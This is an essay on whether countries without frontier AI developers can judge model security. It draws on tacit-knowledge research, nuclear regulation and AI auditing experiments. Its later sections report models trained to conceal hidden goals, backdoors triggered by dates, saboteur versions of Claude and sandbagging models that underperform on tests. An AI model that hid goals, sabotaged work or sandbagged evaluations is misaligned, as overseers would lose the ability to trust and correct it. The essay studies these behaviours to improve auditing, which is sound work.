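# Does a country need to build advanced AI to judge whether AI is secure?

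## The claim and the terms it depends on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and the rest of the world uses them. Governments elsewhere, such as those of Australia and Kenya, therefore have to decide which models to allow in their hospitals, banks and power grids without having built any themselves. They also know that their access can be cut off, because in June 2026 an American export order led one developer to switch off two of its best models worldwide.

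People disagree about whether a country without its own advanced AI developers can judge for itself how dangerous a model is and how well its maker has protected it. Some hold that only those who have built advanced AI can test and secure it well, so such a country will lack the expertise to protect itself. Others reply that testing is a separate skill, which a country can learn or hire, and that these countries mainly lack money, legal power or access to the models.

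A non-building country is one where no home-owned company or institute trains frontier models. Which countries qualify depends on how "home-owned" and "frontier" are defined. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use the location of a developer's headquarters and how much computation it has put into a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations taken from Californian law. France and Canada come close to counting as building countries because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies' estimated computation is below the threshold.

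### How developers make a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer first collects a vast body of text, code and images. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of this material, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make its predictions more accurate. No one has to label the data, because it already contains the correct next piece. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and many other subjects, but it only continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

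Further training changes that. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then on scored tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Both stages involve a great deal of trial and error. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for other countries to catch up, points out that the price people quote for a final training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. If builders do have know-how that outsiders lack, they may well have gained it from those experiments.

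Before release, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns, and watches accounts for misuse. Then it deploys the model, usually as an online service where it can also search the web, run code or work through long tasks as an agent. Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights and train the safeguards out of the model.

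Schwab and colleagues stress that training sets a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. Examining one of those products can't reveal everything the model can do, so assessors also have to test the model itself.

### What a security assessment covers

A security assessment is a judgement, based on tests, of what harm a model could do or enable and how well its safeguards and surrounding systems hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's state testing body, the AI Security Institute, did this work. The institute wrote the paper before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It examined misuse (help with chemical and biological weapons or with hacking), effects on society such as manipulation, whether a model could act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of safeguards.

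The institute used several kinds of test. Automated question sets are cheap and quick. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The institute planned to run the cheap tests first and move to the expensive ones when a result looked worrying. A light check took one to two weeks, including the report, while the most thorough kind could take several weeks of testing.

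Much of the difficulty is in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a hacking task under a plain prompt may pass it with a better prompt, with software tools, or after extra training on similar tasks. Testers who stop too early will report a model as safer than it is. They can also overstate its abilities if they practise on the same tasks they later score. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would, and it thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

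A builder's experience ought to help most with elicitation, because developers run extra training and write software around models every day. Other parts of the job require knowledge that developers mostly lack. Evaluators have to work out how a given skill would lead to a real attack, and the institute notes that this often takes highly sensitive information about particular threat actors. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, found that private companies are short of this national security expertise and have little commercial reason to acquire it.

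### Evaluating a model and securing one

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do. Securing it means protecting its weights, its training and the computers and networks it works in. Someone who says that a country "cannot secure AI" may mean any of these, and countries that build advanced AI have a greater advantage in some than in others.

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying for the training. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes a 2024 scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, the lowest of which is enough to deter hobby hackers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that companies cannot guard these files without the government's help, which would mean that even the builders rely on outsiders for this task. RAND has also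 sketched ways for outsiders to check a developer's security, including government-enforced standards and an industry body that certifies firms. A country that doesn't build advanced AI has few frontier weights to guard, apart from copies of open-weight models, which are already public.

Tampering with training is a harder problem. A developer can train a model to behave normally until some trigger appears, such as a certain date, and then to act differently. Tim Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a committee of the US Congress that models can contain backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". The United States already had many frontier developers, so building advanced AI had not been enough to solve the problem.

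The systems around an AI model are the part that a country controls if it doesn't build the model itself. A hospital can limit which passwords an AI agent holds, separate the agent's network from its other networks and log what the agent does. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), who both work at the University of Surrey, Woodward in computer security, say any organisation can practise this kind of containment without owning a frontier model. The claim about builders' expertise therefore depends mostly on evaluation and the search for tampering.

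### The claim, step by step

Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assessing a frontier model well takes know-how that documents do not fully supply.
2. People gain this know-how by building frontier models.
3. The know-how does not cross borders easily.
4. So a country that builds no frontier models will assess them badly.

Such know-how is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning ability that comes with practice and that nobody has fully written down. An engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong may sense, without being able to explain how, that a low score comes from a badly set up test and is weak evidence about the model.

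The premises support the conclusion only if building is the only way to get the know-how, or at least by far the best. If testers can learn it by testing, a country can train its own. The premise about borders is also weaker than it looks, because engineers take jobs abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski provide evidence for both sides. They refer to "the accumulated know-how of the frontier laboratories, which money alone does not buy", but they also describe experts migrating to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful computers. That migration could easily take experts away from a small country instead of bringing them in.

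The claim also depends on what "badly" means. A ministry deciding whether an AI agent is fit to work in the tax office needs an answer reliable enough for that decision, and it does not have to match the best engineers at OpenAI to get one. A country trying to learn whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen needs a much more reliable answer. A reader can therefore accept the claim for the pathogen and reject it for the tax office.

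### Four meanings of "capacity to build"

The most modest version of the claim is that a government needs staff who have worked at a frontier developer. Fist stated it most plainly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised Washington with models about eight months behind the best American ones, and he wanted a government team that could quickly analyse foreign models and predict what unreleased ones would do. "This requires people who've worked on frontier-scale models," he told the committee, and almost all such people were outside the US government. Seven months later, the Center for a New American Security also said that the expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Evidently, a government does not gain this expertise just by having developers in its country. It has to hire people who have it, and a country that doesn't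 build advanced AI can try to hire them too.

Britain hired some of the leaders of its AI Security Institute from AI developers. The chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But the interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Working at a developer also does not show that someone has trained models. The chief technology officer's team at OpenAI, for example, worked on governance.

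Sub-frontier training at home is a larger undertaking, in which a national company or institute trains models from scratch at a scale well below the frontier. Switzerland has done this with Apertus. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, describes it in BetaNews' *New fully open and transparent large language model launches* as "a means of strengthening AI expertise". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes a permanent laboratory that would maintain expertise by continually adapting the leading open-weight models rather than training its own from scratch.

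A country may also have a foreign-owned developer's laboratory on its soil. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it, so Woodward and Rogoyski count Britain among the countries that host no frontier laboratory. For a country's access to skilled people, a laboratory's location may matter more than its ownership. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a 2023 proposal for a British national laboratory to test AI, credited DeepMind with drawing exceptional talent to London. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that the institute Britain went on to create recruited from DeepMind. But DeepMind and its American owner still decide who may examine its models, unless the law intervenes.

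The most demanding version of the claim is that a country needs a domestically owned frontier developer. Leicht is sceptical of this version but makes the best case for it. He writes that if frontier AI turns out to be decisive in economics and war, and the United States cannot be relied on, a country with no frontier system of its own depends on the goodwill of whoever has one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool data, computing and research to reach the frontier together. *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, from Air Street Press, an investor's publication, states, "You cannot regulate, or be cut off from, an industry you do not have," though it argues for a credible European model and considers parity out of reach. These arguments concern supply, bargaining power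 and markets, and hardly address a country's ability to test AI.

### Who holds which position

Few people argue that a country must own a frontier developer to assess frontier models. Several who want national models say explicitly that they are not aiming for the frontier. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models as an always-on fallback for countries like Germany and Japan, but says they should not compete at the frontier. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* recommends that Australia follow France's example, because losing a foreign service does less harm when a country has a model it controls.

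Simon Kriss, an Australian adviser on AI, comes closer to the security argument. He warned in The Nightly's *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* of espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks unless Australia prioritised building a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others use to build products. He worries about relying on foreign models, a concern that skilled testers would at least partly address. In the same article, Geoff Webb of Monash University doubted that Australia needed an entirely domestic platform, but he wanted Australians to have the skills to understand, develop and control AI systems.

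Woodward and Rogoyski argue most plainly against the claim. They conclude that countries without AI developers need, above all, "not the capacity to train frontier models but the capacity to evaluate" the models they can get, and to contain and run them. The economist Tera Allas, in *AI and sovereignty* (2026), likewise distinguishes training frontier models from having the knowledge and skills to understand and deploy AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises governments to secure predictable access to frontier AI and to invest in the institutions and people needed to evaluate it.

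AI developers tend to call publicly for outside testing of their models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions capable of evaluating frontier AI, and CEPA quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent evaluators embedded inside frontier laboratories. Developers benefit from outside tests because they lend credibility to a product. Amodei's proposal would put evaluators where the builders' knowledge and models already are, so it leaves open how well they would do from a distance.

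### Skill, access and independence

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several conditions as one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), for instance, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, but a country might understand them well without developing any. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) uses finer categories from Reuel and colleagues that separate assessment, access, verification and security.

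Testers need skill, access and independence to produce a credible assessment. Skill is the ability to find whatever weaknesses the model has. Access is the permission and means to examine the model. It ranges from black-box access, where testers can only send inputs and read outputs, to white-box access, where they can use the model's weights to inspect or retrain it. Whether testers get access before release, and for how long, also matters a great deal. Independence means that nobody with a stake in the result chooses the tests, edits the report or can punish its writers.

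A tester can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Developers have the most access to their own models, probably the most skill at elicitation, and the least independence. The conditions also affect one another. Poor access can erode skill, as Grimm complains in *Getting frontier access*, where European Commission staff who must use outdated models for private material lose track of what current ones can do. Hiring from developers raises skill but may bring in people who are still loyal to their former employers or own shares in them. A government that owns or sponsors a national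 champion could probably demand full access to its models, but would also have a strong interest in their passing.

A sound assessment may change nothing if the body that made it lacks the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks this power.

Skill, access and independence each require different evidence. The most direct evidence on skill would come from experiments that give testers with and without experience building advanced AI the same model and the same access, then compare what they find. The record of outside testers also helps, especially the flaws they found that the developer had missed and the flaws they missed themselves. Researchers could study the effect of access by giving the same testers different levels of it, or by looking at how testers' work changed when a company or government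 changed the terms. Laws and testing agreements show whether testers have a right to access or need permission. To assess independence, researchers could check who pays the testers, who may publish without permission, and whether testers with a stake in the results report milder findings than those without one.

Skill and access are seldom easy to separate in real cases. If an institute in a country that doesn't build advanced AI publishes a thin report after a few days of black-box testing, the cause may be poor skill, poor access or both. We can't tell which by comparing the report with the developer's months of white-box work.

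## Theories of expertise: can people judge what they have never built?

Scholars were studying this kind of skill long before anyone tested an AI model. Sociologists followed physicists between laboratories to see how know-how spreads, and economists asked why companies pay for research when they could read other people's. None of them studied AI testers, so their work can make the claim's premises more or less plausible but can't settle them. The British sociologist Harry Collins produced both some of the best evidence for the claim and the main theory against it.

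### What written instructions leave out

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. Collins (1974) studied it in *The TEA Set* by tracing how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser.

The TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", works by sending an electrical discharge through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure a discharge usually collapses into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this with pulses too short for an arc to form, which it sent across the laser rather than along it. It had a working laser early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970, when nobody else had exceeded about half an atmosphere. The parts were cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

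In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. He met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving for a long period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Scientists twice told him of failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

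Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. The builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold it close to the top electrode, while someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. Builders could also make a detail seem more important than it was. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and left the impression that they had to be very precise. One group found them impossible to machine, but a British group filed them roughly to shape,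 an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

All this supports the premise that documents do not fully convey the know-how. A technical report on an AI model could easily have the same gaps, partly because of competition and partly because the developer's engineers may not know which of their habits matter.

The laser study gives much less support to the premise that people learn to *assess* something by building it. Everyone Collins interviewed was trying to make a laser, so we would expect experience of making one to help. Nobody had to judge whether another group's laser was safe. People could also build the device without understanding it, and one builder said he had four contradictory theories of how the later version worked. Collins also warned that he had picked a case that suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and scientists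 had learned little of the relevant skill in their training. Researchers have since found that tacit knowledge plays a part in designing nuclear weapons, but that research also concerns making things rather than assessing them.

### Why firms do their own research

Economists have a theory that comes closer to assessment, because it deals with recognising what other people's knowledge is worth. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

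Their explanation begins with individual memory. People remember new things by linking them to things they already know, so those who know more learn more easily. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who had never programmed. A firm can have a few well-informed people, called gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to everyone else, but their colleagues must know enough to understand the explanations. Research therefore gives a firm both new findings and staff who can understand the findings of others.

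Cohen and Levinthal conclude from this that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because each year's knowledge makes the next year's easier to acquire. They call this danger lockout. The firm also loses the ability to tell how far behind it is, so it may see no reason to invest.

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb. They combined American data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey of research managers, for 1,719 business units in 318 firms. The managers had rated how relevant eleven sciences were to progress in their industries. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find basic science harder to use than applied science, because it is less tailored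 to their needs. Other things being equal, firms spent a larger share of their sales on research where basic science was more relevant (a coefficient of 0.189), but not where applied science was (−0.080). The exception was computer science, which they had classed as applied. Its relevance was associated with research spending about as strongly as that of some of the basic sciences, and they suggested that this was because the field moved so fast.

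The results fit the theory, but they show only how much firms spent. Nobody checked whether the firms that did more research were better judges of outside technology, and the claim about AI depends on that. The theory also does not require a firm to make what it wants to understand. Cohen and Levinthal say firms can build absorptive capacity through research, manufacturing or sending staff for advanced technical training. A testing institute that retrains open-weight models and invents new ways to break safeguards is doing research in their sense. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that a country could judge AI security if it did no technical work on AI and only bought reports about it.

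A supporter of the claim could reply that the experience of training a frontier model is the knowledge most closely related to one. Cohen and Levinthal say that some of a firm's prior knowledge should be very close to the new knowledge, but they want the rest to be diverse. They warn that a group whose members all share one specialist language may shut out ideas from elsewhere. Their data cannot show how close the knowledge needs to be for AI, which experiments would have to test.

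### Talking like a physicist

Collins began interviewing physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus, but he found he could discuss and even argue about their physics with them.

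Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, define interactional expertise as fluency in the language of a specialist practice, gained through long conversation with the people who do it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Managers of technical projects, scientists who review work outside their own narrow speciality, and sports coaches who do not play all rely on interactional expertise.

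This is compatible with the laser study, because Collins and Evans agree that documents are not enough. They think that specialists' conversation carries tacit knowledge that their publications lack, such as which papers their colleagues take seriously. Talking with specialists doesn't teach anyone to build a laser, but Collins and Evans argue that it can teach someone to understand the work well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. The boldest form of their claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that such a person could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that this may be wrong and is hard to prove or disprove.

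In 2000, Collins used this sort of understanding in an argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins told Barish that the team had not learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype's noise was already low enough and that the extra length of the full-size detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the full-size detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could bring new noise, although he considered this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem. Collins had found a difference between what the builders had tested and what they were going to run. AI testers look for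 much the same kind of difference when they ask whether a safeguard that worked in a chat window will still work when the model can run code.

Collins did not think this entitled him to overrule Barish, who was responsible for the decision. But he wondered whether the answer would change if the public were at risk, for example if gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Informed outsiders might then deserve more weight, because scientists used to deciding things among themselves tend to understate their remaining doubts. AI security is much closer to this imagined case than to the real one.

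### The imitation tests

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of Collins's own expertise. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow specialist. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

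By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded, so he arranged a harder test. A physicist at Cardiff University wrote eight new questions, including one about how a detector's sensitivity would change with ten times the laser power. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups of markers, including Collins, then scored each answer from one to four, for a maximum of 32 points.

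| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew the work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Other physicists (average) | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists (average) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists put Collins just behind their own colleagues and well ahead of physicists who worked in the same building. If AI is similar, a good computer scientist with no particular knowledge of frontier models may judge them poorly, while an outsider who has spent years among the people who train them may judge them well. The other social scientists gave everybody between 17 and 20, so they could not tell who knew the subject. This is worrying for governments because a minister without expert staff would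 have the same trouble choosing between two rival assessments of a model.

The second test also exposed a gap in Collins's knowledge. He thought the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why one would build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind. This had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples mattered far more. He could fix gaps like that with a few emails. Losing touch with the people was a bigger problem. When the detectors picked up a promising signal in September 2015, he saved messages from 45 scientists but knew only about 20 of them, so he often could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

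### Objections to the tests and the theory

The tests were limited experiments. They examined only one outsider, Collins, who arranged the second test himself, and they used few judges. The first test excluded mathematical questions and used answers edited to remove obvious signs of style. After the second test, Collins also asked two physicists from unrelated fields to mark the answers, and one gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins found this puzzling and thought style might have played a part.

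A more basic limitation is that both tests measured answers to questions. Collins never had to find a fault in a detector by working on it. AI testers have to carry out elicitation themselves, which takes more than being able to talk well about it.

Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima have attacked the theory itself. They argue that deep understanding always rests on practice, and that imitation tests measure the judges' skill at thinking of revealing questions more than the pretender's knowledge. In their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans accept that the judges affect the result, but say that a pretender still has to produce plausible answers and must have learned them somewhere. Colour-blind people, for example, have heard others talk about colours all their lives. Ribeiro had earlier worked with Collins and Evans on *Experiments with interactional expertise*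 (2006), in which people immersed in a group's talk did as well as people who also shared its practices. Collins and Evans concede that watching the work may speed up learning.

Another complaint, from Evan Selinger and John Mix in *On interactional expertise*, is that Collins treats activists, journalists, sociologists and science administrators as equally knowledgeable. This would be a danger in AI, where many people can talk fluently about models. Collins and Evans answer that interactional expertise comes in degrees and takes years to acquire. They would not grant it to someone who has only sat in a classroom, or to parents who read widely about the MMR vaccine and became convinced that it had caused their children's autism.

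None of these objections shows that people gain the relevant know-how only by building. Even if Ribeiro and Lima are right that understanding requires practice, testing is also a practice. Someone who breaks safeguards every day has contributory expertise in doing so, and needs interactional expertise only for the part of the job that depends on knowing how developers train models. Collins and Evans say that outsiders who improve a technical decision more often do so with a skill of their own than with fluency in the specialists' language. Their example is a group of sheep farmers who knew things that the scientists advising on their land did not. An intelligence agency that knows how a particular group of hackers works is in a similar position when it tests an AI model.

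### The intelligent customer

The company that runs a nuclear power station may not have designed the reactor, so regulators have had to decide what the company must understand. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the capability to understand when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it more briefly as the competence to specify a product or service and then assess whether it meets the specification.

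The operator must keep this capability inside its own organisation. ONR prefers direct employment but also allows staff on loan from a parent company and "embedded" contractors, who train and work under the operator's arrangements. It expects the operator to say which posts carry the responsibility, check that the people in them are competent, audit how well the system works, and plan the transfer of expert design knowledge from the vendor. If an outside designer keeps the detailed knowledge, ONR wants the operator's own design staff to act as its intelligent customer.

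ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to events at the nuclear construction sites of Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010.

Even for a technology as dangerous as nuclear power, regulators do not think a company has to build something to judge it, but they do not let it leave the judging to the seller. The guide sets out a rule and does not measure how well intelligent customers judge. A nuclear operator also has advantages that a government buying AI may lack. Its licence requires it to make sure that contractors hand over relevant records, so it has to write this into its contracts, and a vendor that wants the sale has to agree. It can also check the reactor against a design and a safety case, a documented argument for why the plant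 is safe. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a frontier model, because even its developer has to test it to find out what training has produced. An intelligent customer for AI therefore has to be able to run tests as well as read about them.

### From persons and firms to countries

These theories are about people, laboratories and firms, but the claim is about countries. Anyone who uses the theories to support the claim has to assume that a country whose companies have built no frontier models is like a person who has built none.

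This assumption works best for the everyday running of a government. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or paying consultants, and they cite research showing that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate. A ministry that recruits one brilliant engineer from a frontier developer would have the same problem, because the engineer would be a gatekeeper, explaining outside knowledge to colleagues who could not follow the explanation. Lockout also seems plausible, because a government with no technical staff may not notice that the assessments it relies on are poor, and so may never see a reason to hire any.

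In another respect, the comparison with firms supports the view that a country can judge AI without building it. Cohen and Levinthal think the knowledge a firm cannot buy is mostly knowledge of itself, such as its routines, its needs and who does what. A country already has that kind of knowledge about its own hospitals and power grid, and a foreign developer does not. The country lacks technical skill, which people take with them when they change jobs.

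Collins and Evans say that an individual can learn the language of a practice without practising, but a society cannot, because the language would not exist unless somebody did the work. Taber, reviewing a later book by Collins, describes the related idea that some tacit knowledge is held by society and that individuals draw on it. One might conclude that a country with no builders will have nobody to learn from, which seems at first to support the claim that a country must build advanced AI to judge whether it is secure.

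But the society in question is the community of people who do the work and talk to one another, and its boundaries need not match a country's. Collins worked in Cardiff and kept up with gravitational-wave physics by flying to conferences, often more than half a dozen times a year. The British laser builders got their skill from Canada and the United States and hardly cooperated with one another. Excluding the government laboratory that helped most of the others, the British laboratories formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of those pairs neither laboratory knew of the other's work on the laser. A Scottish university got its help from American scientists who came from the same doctoral research group as one of its own members. Friendship and rivalry mattered more than nationality, which weakens the premise that know-how does not cross borders easily.

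A country can make such connections deliberately by placing staff at a developer or a foreign testing institute for a year or two, hiring engineers who have worked abroad, and paying for doctorates in the places where the research happens. One of the laser links began with only a letter and was fragile until students started working at the other laboratory.

The claim has some force here, however, because contact has to continue. Collins fell behind within a few years of cutting down on meetings, in a field that moved more slowly than AI does now. An engineer who leaves a developer to join a government institute will presumably go out of date sooner. A country would need a steady supply of people and conversations, which the builders can cut off. In the laser network, almost every laboratory said it preferred to give information to people who had something to give back. A country could offer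 good intelligence on hackers, or testers who find faults that the developer missed. Without either, it may be unable to keep its expertise up to date, although building a frontier model would be an extremely expensive way to gain something to trade.

A country can even benefit from having no AI developer of its own. One laser laboratory would not show a visiting scientist how it used its beam to damage mirrors. Collins later saw the same apparatus, and supposed the laboratory let him because he was not a competitor. An AI company might likewise show more to testers from a country with no rival company than to testers whose government funds one.

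## Experiments on what AI testers need to know and have

Collins tested his own expertise by answering questions. AI researchers can set a harder test, called an auditing game. They plant a fault in a model, give the model to testers who do not know what the fault is, and see who finds it. Because the researchers know the fault, they can score the testers, which nobody can do when a company hands over a real model.

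### Looking for a planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which four teams looked for a model's hidden goal. The researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even where that software was wrong, and then trained it not to reveal this. Three teams found the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only exchange messages with the model.

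This fits the view that outsiders mainly lack access, but the evidence is weak. Only one team played without the weights and data, and it may have been weaker or unluckier than the others. The other teams got both, so we can't tell which mattered.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, which start afresh every time. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it in 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so these percentages may overstate their ability. Success depended on interpretability tools, which show the activity inside a model, and on a tool for searching the training data. The need for training data is a problem for a country that hopes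 to rely on open-weight models, because companies that publish a model's weights usually keep its training data private.

A result from one model may not hold for others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was always the same agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, so its own ability stayed the same while its tools and access changed. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

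| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three unusual ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and the results of an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

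The three unusual ways of prompting are to have the model continue a piece of raw text, finish an answer whose first words the tester has written, or write the next message a user might send. These methods helped only when the prompts were well prepared. Without help, the investigator never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Once a second model wrote the prompts, the same access led to far more discoveries. Knowing how to use a given level of access is a testing skill that does not obviously require experience of training frontier models.

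Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the strongest training against disclosure. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These results do not show that testers can do without the weights. The investigator was an AI agent that often failed to turn good evidence into the right guess, and it had no training data to search. A human expert might have used the internal tools better. The best ways of prompting also require the developer's consent, because they cannot be used through a chat service that accepts only ordinary messages.

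A human reviewer made a large difference in an auditing exercise at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then read the most suspicious conversations and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Individual conversations contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the automated auditor lost it when summarising thousands of them.

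Bowman succeeded by reading and judging, which doesn't require training models, although knowing how Claude normally behaves presumably helped him. The saboteurs made no special effort to hide. Testing the claim about builders would require giving the same conversations to an expert who had never worked for a developer, which nobody did. The games varied the testers' tools, access and use of human judgement, but not whether they had built a frontier model.

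A country could run part of that comparison itself. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their investigator, so an institute in any country can practise on the models and check its staff's findings against known answers. It can also use AI agents for some of the auditing, but if it rents them from a frontier developer, it will depend on foreign companies for the testing agents as well as the model being tested.

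### When a model hides what it can do

A model may perform below its true ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed in some tests. It also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second team of the same size had to identify the two underperforming models. At first, this team had 160 person-hours and access to the weights, but could not train the models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train them.

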